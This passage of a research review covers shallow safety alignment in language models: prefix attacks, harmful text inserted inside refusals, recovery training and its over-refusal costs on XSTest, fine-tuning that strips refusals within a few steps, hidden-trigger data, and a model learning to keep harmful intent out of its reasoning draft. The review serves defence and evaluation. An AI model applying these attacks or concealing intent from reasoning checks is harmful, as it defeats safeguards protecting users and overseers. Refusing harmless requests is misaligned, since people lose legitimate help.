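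One way to test the third explanation is to move the decision. *ShallowDefend*, a defence for multi-turn conversations, trains a model to assess a request and write a token that commits it to a decision before it replies. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that the KL divergence spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades. Changing the decision by hand also made replies safer or less safe. The peak moved with the decision, as Young's theory predicts, and position alone cannot explain that. This result doesn't rule out Lyu and colleagues' explanation, because the decision is also the token that would be hardest for the untrained model to predict.

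To tell those two apart, one could look at late tokens that are uncertain but harmless, such as the choice between "help" and "assist" in a refusal. Supervised fine-tuning would make the demonstrator's word more likely. A harm score on the model's own responses would score both words the same, so its updates would cancel on average. Comparing the two kinds of training at such tokens could show which mechanism operates in each.

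Another experiment would keep the whole-response score but begin each response in reinforcement learning with a harmful opening already written. If the model learned to stop and refuse, the original problem was that training hardly ever reached such openings. If it didn't learn this, either refusing at that point didn't raise the score, or the model did it too rarely for training to reinforce it.

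### Can standard objectives produce deep alignment?

Young concludes that standard alignment objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however good the optimisation. The two-token example shows how much this depends on the grader. Without limits on what the model can represent, the response distribution that minimises the objective is

$$P^*(y)\propto P_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}(y)}.$$

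If every answer that starts with "Sure" counts as harmful, the exponential factor is the same for both second tokens and cancels, so the probability of turning back does not change from the base model, as Young concludes. If answers that turn back count as safe, the odds of turning back rise by a factor of $e^\lambda$. With $\lambda=3$, a base probability of 10% becomes 69%.

A grader that reads the whole response would often accept an answer that stops before giving any harmful detail. When it does, the standard objective favours recovery, and the difficulty is finding responses that recover by sampling. Better optimisation or more exploration could then help.

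Because all token positions share the same parameters, an update that makes refusals likely at the first token also changes predictions at the hundredth. Young shows in an appendix that the KL divergence beyond the horizon can therefore be above zero. He calls this change incidental and proves that it is uncorrelated with expected harm.

But the proof relies on harm being constant beyond the horizon, and nothing can correlate with a constant. The same proof would apply to a change that made the model recover from harmful text every time, so it doesn't show that learning to refuse at the start fails to carry over to later positions. Young also predicts that, at late positions, the aligned model will differ from the base model but be no more likely to recover from harmful text, which experiments can check.

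Checking it requires measuring recovery as well as KL divergence. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, trains reasoning models for safety with automatically checkable rewards. It reports a high KL divergence throughout responses to safety prompts and little change on general prompts. This shows that training changed predictions at later tokens, but Young expects incidental change to produce a high KL too.

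Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured both predictions at later token positions and recovery in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They took three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, whose safety behaviour others had removed, and trained them with ordinary DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. They then compared the log-probability of each token in unsafe responses before and after training. Between positions 20 and 100, the log-probability fell by 3.3 on average, so a typical token became about 27 times less likely.

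They also tried a version of DPO that presents the pairs from easy to hard and updates the reference model between stages. It keeps the standard DPO loss on whole responses, yet the average fall at those positions was 9.0. The models also resisted prefix attacks better, which suggests that the probability didn't just shift from one harmful word to another. The average attack success rate was 86% before training, 45% after ordinary DPO and 23% after the staged version.

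These results contradict the broad conclusion that standard objectives cannot reach later tokens, because Young counts DPO as a standard objective. They don't contradict the theorem, which averages over responses the model writes itself. DPO trains on unsafe responses that someone supplies. It lowers the probability of the fiftieth token of such a response given the 49 harmful tokens before it, a context that the model's own samples would seldom reach.

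Some evidence suggests that differences between aligned and base models late in a response matter for safety. Bach and colleagues lowered the scores of base-favoured tokens while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing. This exaggerated the changes made by training, and the success rate of prefix attacks fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Exaggerating the changes should not have helped if they were unrelated to safety. However, the harmful openings were only four tokens long, so the model may still have been in the part of the response that training had changed most.

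A model may also detect harm late in a response but continue anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers. Most well-aligned models then refused over 95% of the time, even deep into the answer. Without the markers, Gemma-2-9b-it refused to continue in at most 1.3% of cases after 500 harmful tokens. A simple classifier distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with more than 99.5% accuracy, using the models' activations at the inserted markers.

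The classifier alone doesn't show what safety training added, because a base model may represent harm too. The refusals are better evidence of what it added. In training, they nearly always come straight after those markers, and the models seem to have learned to refuse there rather than wherever they detect harm. Part of the reason they appear to lack safety knowledge at later tokens is therefore that they haven't learned to stop when they recognise harm there.

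### Preference data with the ends cut off

Early tokens also matter most in general preference training. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the same opening share of both responses in each preference pair and trained on that. The table shows the RewardBench accuracy of reward models trained on three datasets. The last column gives the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO on the Skywork data. All figures are percentages.

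| Share of each response kept | Reward model, Skywork | Reward model, UltraFeedback | Reward model, RLHFlow | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9 | 73.9 | 66.0 | 24.9 |
| 50% | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 25.2 |
| 40% | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.7 | 24.9 |
| 33% | 70.0 | 70.2 | 62.4 | 23.5 |
| 25% | 69.9 | 63.6 | 55.6 | 21.1 |

The model's win rate before DPO was 21.5%, so training on half of each response gave the full benefit and training on a quarter gave none. The 0.3-point gain from cutting responses in half could easily be due to chance. The larger gain for the RLHFlow reward model came almost entirely from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. On Skywork, the total stayed steady because a fall in accuracy on chat offset a rise on reasoning.

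In the Skywork data, the later text of a response mattered least for safety comparisons. The reward model's accuracy on these comparisons was 80.3% with only the first quarter of each response and 82.2% with full responses. This small difference would be expected if one response in each pair usually starts by refusing and the other by complying.

The result is weaker than the one for safety training, because half of a response can be hundreds of tokens. When Qi, Qiu and colleagues kept only the first tenth of each UltraFeedback response, average test accuracy across four tasks fell from 88% to 70.5%. Cutting both responses in a pair by the same percentage also preserves which one was longer, and reward models often use length as a cue.

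In a separate comparison, they found that a DPO model differed most from its reference model at early tokens, much as in the safety experiments. They warn that training on shortened responses may improve benchmark scores while moving the model further from what people value. If the wrong area appears in the second half of the ocean answer, a team that keeps only the first half of each response removes the mistake and cannot train the model against it.

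## Training and testing recovery at later positions

In a prefix attack, someone writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue from there. The attack often works on models that have learned to refuse mainly at the first few tokens. Anyone who runs an open model can carry out the attack, and Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic's interface for Claude also allowed it. Recovery training tries to fix the weakness by teaching a model to stop and refuse even after harmful text has begun.

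### What a signal for recovery requires

An example with invented numbers shows what such training needs. At step 1, a model complies with a harmful request with probability 0.01 and otherwise refuses. If it complies, at step 2 it either continues or turns back, each with probability 0.5. A harmful answer scores 1 and a safe one scores 0. For answers that reach step 2, the gradient on the log-odds of turning back has size 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if turning back changes the score. The table shows this size multiplied by the share of answers that reach step 2.

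| What the score depends on | All answers start from the prompt | Half of the answers start after compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 only | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2 as well | 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 | about 0.126 |

If the score depends on step 2 as well as step 1, starting half of the answers after the model has already complied makes training's push toward recovery 50 times as strong. Starting more answers there doesn't help if the score depends only on step 1.

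The difference is just as large with GRPO, which learns only from groups whose answers get different scores. In groups of eight answers, all eight end safely 96% of the time when they start from the prompt, but more than 99% of groups contain both safe and unsafe endings when the answers start after compliance.

The training signal is also weaker if the model rarely turns back to begin with. When its chance of turning back is 1% instead of 50%, the gradient at step 2 falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, and 92% of the groups that start after compliance contain no recovery to reinforce. Training on demonstrations avoids this problem because it minimises the negative logarithm of the refusal's probability, and the gradient of that loss is 0.99 when the probability is 1%.

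### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues built such demonstrations from 256 triplets, each with a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model reads the instruction and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, then learns to write the refusal. They minimised

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\big],$$

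with $\alpha=0.2$. The loss covers the refusal but not the harmful tokens before it, so the model does not learn to write those. In the second term, $x'$ is an ordinary instruction and $y'$ is the original model's own answer, which keeps the model's other behaviour in place.

In half the cases $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. In the other half it is a random whole number from 1 to 100, so the model has to switch to refusing at many different points in a harmful answer. The switch is abrupt, because the harmful answer may stop mid-sentence.

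The model trained this way was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already been through safety training. The table shows attack success rates, the percentage of attacks that led to harmful output.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
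| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Changed sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The suffix attack, GCG, searches for a string that, when added to the request, makes a compliant opening likely. Recovery training also helped against GCG, but less than against supplied openings. All the supplied openings were within the range of lengths used in training, so the results do not show how the model would handle longer ones.

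Recovery training at first seemed to make the model only slightly less helpful. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But ordinary instructions are a poor test for needless refusals. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested recovery training on five models with 50 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. They used released models where these existed and otherwise ran the original code. Each cell shows the result before and after recovery training.

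| Model | Harmless XSTest prompts answered (%) | Conversation score (0–10) | Average success of six jailbreak attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72 → 30 | 6.0 → 5.0 | 14.2 → 2.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 98 → 26 | 6.4 → 3.8 | 10.9 → 2.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 98 → 40 | 6.8 → 4.0 | 40.9 → 2.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 100 → 100 | 6.8 → 6.8 | 47.5 → 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94 → 98 | 7.0 → 4.8 | 28.5 → 9.0 |

After training, three models refused most of the 50 harmless prompts, a change too large to be chance even with so few prompts. They still answered about 97% of 1,000 ordinary instructions, so a team that tested only ordinary instructions would have missed the problem. On Gemma2-9B, the training prevented few attacks and caused no extra refusals on XSTest. Only Qwen2.5-14B became much safer without refusing more harmless prompts, but its conversation score fell.

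### Penalising a failure to recover

Young proposes adding recovery to the training objective. Let $R$ be a set of tokens that often begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", and let $Q$ be a collection of harmful texts that the developers supply. The objective becomes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}(y)]+\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\big(1-P_\theta(y_t\in R\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]+D_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}).$$

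At every position in each harmful text, the middle term penalises the model according to the probability that it would not recover there. Training therefore covers harmful contexts, and the loss in each context depends on what the model would do next. The weight $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma$ reduces it at later positions.

Suppose the base model would turn back at some position with probability $p_0$, and the ordinary harm score can no longer change. The best recovery probability is then

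$$P^*=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\mu\gamma^{t-1}\right),$$

so the penalty shifts the log-odds of turning back by $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$. With a base probability of 1% and a shift of 5, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The same shift does almost nothing where the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of recovering. Young calculates that reaching 50% from there would take a shift of 13.8.

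Shrinking the penalty at later positions quickly weakens the protection. If $\mu=5$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the shift at the hundredth position is 1.85, which raises a base probability of 1% to only 6%. Keeping $\gamma$ at 1 preserves the 60%, but results in a KL divergence of about 2.1 at each such position. These figures assume that harmful prefixes are equally common in $Q$ and in the model's own output. A model with safety training rarely writes them, so the KL term gives them less weight and the penalty has a stronger effect.

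The result is purely theoretical and describes the best possible policy, not how training would reach it. The gradient of the penalty is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current probability of recovery, so training that starts at a 1% probability would progress slowly at first, as in the two-step example. Training on recovery examples gives a much larger initial gradient.

The penalty also measures recovery by a single token. A model could write "Sorry" and then continue with the harmful answer, so a team would have to judge the text that follows as well. Young adds that stopping midway is sometimes worse than finishing the answer and giving context.

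### Harmful text inside a refusal

Recovery examples place the harmful text at the start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues tested later positions by cutting a refusal at a random point, inserting the opening of a harmful answer, and having the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time against both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it, even though the answer still began with a refusal. It requires the same control over the model's answer as a prefix attack.

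Their training method looks for the insertion points where the model is weakest. For each refusal, it samples 32 positions and inserts 50 harmful tokens at each. It then scores every resulting context $\tau$ with

$$\Phi(\tau)=H(\tau)-R(\tau).$$

Here $H$ is the average log-probability of the next tokens of the harmful answer, and $R$ is the highest average log-probability among four short refusals. The method picks the context with the largest $\Phi$, where the model is most likely to continue the harmful answer relative to refusing, and trains the model to write the refusal from there. Half of the loss comes from this training and half from ordinary instructions.

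The table compares this with training on harmful prefixes of 50 tokens and, for one model, on plain refusals. Each cell gives attack success rates for 25 and 100 harmful tokens.

| Model | Harmful text in training | Attack inside a refusal (%) | Attack at the start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 76.6 / 85.8 | 75.3 / 84.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | At the start | 18.4 / 34.3 | 3.8 / 20.9 |
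| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Inside a refusal | 2.7 / 5.9 | 6.5 / 21.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | At the start | 18.3 / 35.3 | 1.3 / 29.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Inside a refusal | 1.9 / 10.4 | 1.6 / 23.1 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | At the start | 13.2 / 24.8 | 7.1 / 22.6 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | Inside a refusal | 0.3 / 6.6 | 13.8 / 29.2 |

Training on later insertions protected all three models against later insertions much better than prefix training did. Against prefix attacks, it did about as well as prefix training on Llama-2, better on Llama-3.1 when the prefix was long, and worse on Gemma at every length. A team that expects both kinds of attack should therefore train on both.

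Lyu and colleagues describe the transfer from prefix training to later insertions as poor. That seems too harsh, since on Llama-2 prefix training removed about three quarters of the successful attacks with 25 tokens. Recovery learned at one position partly carries over to others. Their own method both uses later positions and picks the worst one, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage comes from each change.

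In every row, attack success rises with the amount of harmful text. All the training spans were 50 tokens long, and varying the length, as Qi and colleagues did, might help with longer attacks. On Llama-2, training on later insertions also cut the success rate of the suffix attack from 34.5% to 2.5%, which suggests the training does more than teach the model to recognise one kind of insertion.

### Scoring a draft and the answer separately

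Reasoning models can also practise recovery in their reasoning, before they reply. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model draft a summary of the answer it would give, check the draft against safety rules, and then write its reply, which is all the user sees. The draft is meant to expose disguised requests, which may look innocent until the model tries to answer them.

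In the reinforcement learning version, a safety classifier gives one point for a safe draft and one for a safe reply. A harmful draft followed by a refusal scores one point, and a harmful draft followed by a harmful reply scores none. GRPO can therefore reinforce the recovery even if every draft in the group is harmful, which it could not do if a harmful draft determined the whole score.

But the reward also makes harmful drafts rarer, and Cao and colleagues report that the trained model writes safe ones. As in the two-step example, the model then gets less and less practice at recovering from harmful drafts. Rewarding the draft also trains the model's written reasoning, so a model may learn to keep harmful intentions out of the draft without giving them up.

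The supervised version keeps harmful drafts in about 35,000 of its roughly 80,000 examples. Each of these contains a harmful request, a harmful draft, a safety check and a suitable reply. The transition from draft to reply reads more naturally than the abrupt joins in Qi and colleagues' examples. But the model also learns to write the harmful draft, which anyone who runs the model themselves can read.

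A recovery can end in a supportive reply instead of a flat refusal. Cao and colleagues used such replies as the target for 524 requests about self-harm, because a refusal could itself do damage.

### Strengthening the early decision

*ShallowDefend* takes the opposite approach and concentrates safety training on the assessment and decision label ("comply" or "refuse") that the model writes before its reply. The method targets conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

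In one version, a simple rule sets the reward. A response gets 1 if its final label is correct and it contains a reply, and 0 otherwise. The researchers can check the label because they know which training conversations came from a harmful request. The reply is required because the model could otherwise get the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping. In another version, a judge model scores the reply itself, and the model may also choose to redirect the user safely.

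The table gives percentages. The safety figure is the average over five sets of multi-turn attacks, and XSTest and XSB contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Safe replies | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, original | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, rule reward | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, judge reward | 92.9 | 21.6 | 50.0 |
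| Qwen3-8B, original | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, rule reward | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, judge reward | 87.6 | 16.8 | 42.6 |

With the rule reward, Qwen3-8B went from refusing about one in six XSB requests to refusing more than half. The paper calls this "somewhat higher over-refusal", which understates the increase.

The label accounts for most of the safety gain. When the researchers removed it and kept the assessment, safety fell on every test, and the model was less safe than the original model against attacks written by people. Removing the assessment and keeping the label reduced safety much less, but the model refused more harmless requests than it did with the full method.

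The rule reward ignores the content of the reply, so it does not directly train the model to write a safe one after a wrong label. Yet when the researchers forced the label "comply", the Llama model trained with the rule reward stayed about as safe as usual, while the untrained models became much less safe. This result is evidence against Young's prediction that training will not improve recovery at positions that cannot affect the score. The improvement probably spread through the parameters that all positions share.

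The protection has limits, which the researchers tested by forcing the label "refuse" and then supplying the opening of a harmful reply. A few tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model stayed safe with short openings and gradually lost its protection as they got longer, while the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than its untrained version. *ShallowDefend* treats such attacks as out of scope because its method assumes that the attacker controls only the user's messages, which developers can't assume if they release a model's weights.

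### Several independent ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong's own method also trains without harmful openings. It builds on the finding that many models' refusals depend heavily on one direction in their activations, so an attack that suppresses that direction can make the model comply. The method finds such a direction, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without it. It then finds the next direction, blocks both, and repeats this ten times. The resulting model should still refuse if an attack suppresses one of these directions.

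Six jailbreak attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across five models, and the models answered most harmless prompts. The training data included 200 other prompts from XSTest, which gave the method an advantage over recovery training on that test.

Coalson and Hong then tried prefix attacks, supplying the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer. Average success fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but that average describes none of the five models well. Success stayed between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama3-8B and averaged about 6% on the other four. On Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B it never exceeded 5.5%, and longer prefixes made little difference.

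The method also worked best on Llama3-8B against ordinary jailbreaks, with an average attack success rate of 0.5%. A team that tested only those jailbreaks would have considered it the safest of the five models. The other results show that some models can learn to recover without seeing a harmful opening in training, but the ordinary tests did not show which ones would. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on prefixes.

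### How to test recovery

Young recommends measuring the chance of recovery at several positions, not just the refusal rate at the start. A test can use the same harmful requests while varying where the harmful text appears and how long it is. Some lengths should be well beyond those used in training, since attack success on Lyu and colleagues' prefix-trained Llama-2 rose from 3.8% with 25 tokens to 20.9% with 100. The positions should include the start of the answer, a point inside a refusal and, if the model writes a draft or a decision first, the point just after it. Each condition should also be run on the model before recovery training, because it may already recover on its own.

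The harmful text used for testing should differ from the training text in more than its exact words. If one model wrote all the harmful answers and a team splits them at random between training and testing, the test may only measure whether the trained model recognises their style. It is better to keep some sources, subjects and formats entirely out of training. A team can also hold out one kind of attack, as Lyu and colleagues did when they tested a prefix-trained model on later insertions.

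The judge should read everything the model writes after the supplied text and base its verdict on that alone. If the judge also counts the supplied text, a model that recovers immediately may still appear harmful. Searching for refusal phrases can make a harmful answer appear safe, because an answer can open with a complete refusal and then turn harmful, as the insertion attack shows. Recording how much harmful text the model writes before it recovers also helps, since an answer that stops after 200 harmful tokens may already have given away the important information.

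The XSTest results show why every version of the model also needs testing on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Recovery training teaches a model to break off in the middle of an answer, so the model may also learn to abandon harmless answers. A test that starts only from prompts would miss this, so a team can also supply the first half of a chemistry lesson or a crime story and see whether the model finishes it.

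If a model fails to recover 5% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Coalson and Hong measured a similar effect with small random changes to the prompt. The recovery-trained Llama2-7B had given a harmful answer to 41% of requests after 1,200 attempts and to 58% after 7,200. A test should therefore sample several continuations for each supplied opening and report both the average failure rate and the share of requests with at least one failure.

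The results should list each model, length and position separately, with the number of cases behind each figure, because small samples can miss rare failures. If a model recovers in all of 50 cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. With 330 cases and no failures, that limit would fall to about 0.9%.

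## Testing whether safe behaviour lasts and generalises

When people call safety training deep, they may mean that safe behaviour holds late in a response, that it survives further training, or that it carries over to new situations for the reasons the developers intended. A model can have one of these properties without the others, so a team has to test each separately.

Suppose recovery training teaches a model only to write "I cannot fulfil your request" whenever the text so far looks like an answer to a dangerous request. The model passes every prefix test because it stops after five harmful tokens or five hundred. But a customer may be able to remove this habit within minutes by fine-tuning the model on a few dozen harmful answers. The habit also wouldn't stop the model, working as an agent on a server, from deleting a colleague's backups to free space on a full disk, because the delete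 command doesn't look like an answer to a dangerous request.

Results also vary across attacks. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that its training helped most against prefix attacks. Against jailbreak prompts written by people, the share of harmful requests that got through at least once fell from 90.6% to 61.6% on Qwen3-8B, but the average success rate of those prompts rose on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

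An automated judge may not detect that a model has learned only a refusal pattern. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the training data of guard models, which classify other models' output as harmful or harmless. In one dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "unharmful". A guard trained on such data can learn to rely on refusal wording and give less weight to the rest of the answer.

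### How quickly fine-tuning removes refusals

In 2024, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate was 1.5% before fine-tuning, 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Each step used 64 examples, so six steps amounted to fewer than four passes over the data. Fine-tuning changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens.

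Training on harmless data also raised attack success, to 13.6% after ten steps on a dataset of database queries and to 22.1% after ten steps on dialogue summaries. Qi and colleagues suggest that this happened because of how answers begin. Chat training had made the model assign high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples began with the answer itself. The mismatch produced large updates at the positions where refusals also begin.

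Newer models are still fragile. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate to over 70% on Gemma-2-2B and 72–79% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### A loss that guards the first tokens

Since fine-tuning does most of its damage at the start of the response, Qi and colleagues designed a loss that restricts change there:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right].$$

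Here $D$ is the customer's data, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is a frozen copy of the model before fine-tuning, and $\beta_t$ sets how tightly the loss holds position $t$. The gradient is the one from ordinary fine-tuning, with each token's push multiplied by

$$w_t=2\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

The two models agree at the start, so the weight is 1. It shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more likely. Once a token has become 20 times as likely, the weight is 0.85 with $\beta_t=0.1$ but only 0.005 with $\beta_t=2$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so fine-tuning soon stops changing the probabilities of the first five tokens but continues to change those of later ones.

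With this loss, attack success after fine-tuning on the harmful examples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The run with this loss also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps (warm-up), and the ordinary run did not. The table shows the effect of each change separately. The last column shows ordinary fine-tuning of a model that had already been through recovery training. All figures are attack success rates in per cent.

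| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Warm-up only | New loss only | New loss and warm-up | Ordinary, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 | 55.2 |
| "Obedient agent" persona | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 | 53.9 |
| Hidden trigger, trigger present | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 | 80.0 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

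The new loss provides most of the protection against harmful answers, but it needs the warm-up to lower the rate from 29.1% to 4.6%. For harmless data, the warm-up alone provides nearly all the benefit, and it takes no extra effort to implement.

The new loss made fine-tuning less effective on some ordinary tasks. It raised Llama-2's accuracy on school maths problems from 25.5% to 37.4%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 41.7%. Scores for summaries and database queries were at most 1.6 points lower than under ordinary fine-tuning, and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT lost nothing on maths. Applying the tight setting to every token cut attack success to 0.5%, but maths accuracy fell to 2.1%. With the loose setting on every token, attack success was 86.2%.

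This method protects safety by preserving the model's tendency to open with a refusal, but it adds no ability to recover later in a response. Prefix attacks often worked on this model even before fine-tuning, and nothing in the loss would change that. The method also requires the defender to run the fine-tuning, since anyone who has the weights can use an ordinary loss.

Recovery training has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Prefix attacks rarely succeeded against it, and it limited the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data still raised the attack success rate to 55.2%. Adding it to the new loss and warm-up gave no consistent improvement.

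### Newer tests of the approach

Two studies from 2026 compared the loss with their own methods, and it did worse in both. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on 4,500 maths problems mixed with 500 harmful examples. With the loss, attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 61.3% on one benchmark and 78.5% on another, compared with 81.5% and 87.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The loss gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more protection on the first benchmark, where attack success was 10.9%, but the model's maths accuracy was 56.0%, about the same as before training, compared with 81.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

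*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with Llama-3.1-8B. With its method, an average of 25.1% of responses across four tasks were harmful, compared with 70.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. On one task, the share of harmful responses rose from 21.5% to 33.3% as the harmful share of the data grew from 5% to 30%. The model's win rate on general instructions fell from 43.9% to 33.6%, but its maths accuracy was higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

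These figures differ so much that the protection must depend heavily on the model, the data and the settings. Researchers also have little reason to tune a rival method carefully. Both studies used guard models to judge the answers, so refusal wording may have made some answers look safer than they were.

The new methods did much better in their inventors' tests, and they too act on the decision to refuse. Lu and colleagues take a few harmful requests and pull the model's final internal state at the end of each one back towards its original value. That state determines the first token of the reply. This reduced the average share of harmful responses to 5.7% without lowering average task performance, and a single request achieved most of the effect.

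Wang and colleagues instead preserve the model's confidence in 50 tokens that safety training had made more likely, such as "I" and "cannot". Unlike the loss of Qi and colleagues, theirs applies throughout the response. It uses the original model's predictions as the target, but that model also becomes less confident about refusing once the context includes part of a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues therefore mixed into the target the predictions the original model makes when given the answer without the request. In their test on news classification, this cut attack success on one benchmark from 51.5% to 10.5%.

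Neither approach makes prefix attacks fail on a model that was already vulnerable to them. When Bach and colleagues tried to restore safety at late positions after task fine-tuning had weakened it, prefix attacks still succeeded 44.5% of the time.

### Whether trained values outlast ordinary training

Safe behaviour includes more than refusals. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested whether an outlook learned in training survives. They used two released versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to answer from a philosophy of impermanence, partly to make the model less likely to cause harm out of self-interest. Both versions learned from example answers, but one was first trained on documents about the philosophy.

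They then trained both versions on ordinary instructions, with answers written by the original Qwen model. At its worst point, the first version had lost 88% of its improvement in fictional scenarios that tempt a model to do harm, while the second had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap is only suggestive. Both models' scores on difficult science questions recovered during the same training, so a team that tracked only capability would have thought the training was going well.

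Some evidence suggests that safe behaviour can survive reinforcement learning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a small Claude model on documents about the principles the company wants its models to follow. The benefit persisted during later reinforcement learning, and behaviour kept improving. But that later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. Reinforcement learning aimed purely at capability would be a harder test, which de la Fuente and Conmy leave to future work.

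### How much a new output layer can reproduce

Researchers can study what a model has learned by testing how little of that knowledge is needed to reproduce its behaviour. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) defines superficial knowledge as what a model can acquire by restyling its choice of tokens, without changing how it relates tokens to one another.

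A language model turns its input $x$ into an internal summary $f(x)$, and a final matrix $W$ converts the summary into a score for each possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues froze everything in the base model and trained only an addition to this matrix, so that the scores became

$$(W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W)\,f_{\text{base}}(x).$$

They chose $\Delta W$ to make the resulting predictions as close as possible to the chat model's. The table gives percentages for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2.

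| Test | Base model | Base model with new output layer | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions answered harmfully | 66 / 80 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Maths problems solved | 3.7 / 6.6 | 14.0 / 22.6 | 23.0 / 32.4 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34 / 23 | 66 / 55 | 68 / 71 |

The new output layer reproduced all of the measured safety but only part of the improvement in maths. The modified model's predictions nearly matched the chat model's for about the first ten tokens, but a gap remained at later positions.

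The experiment shows that a model can refuse plain harmful questions without any new internal processing. The base model's internal summary may already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so that the new layer only has to connect that distinction to words such as "I cannot". The experiment doesn't show that the chat model refuses in this way, and two models that both score zero could behave very differently under attack or as agents.

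When Chen, Perin and colleagues attached the extracted layer to a model whose safety had been compromised, it recovered 88% of the effects of alignment without lowering scores on a general knowledge test.

### Attacks that combine familiar tricks

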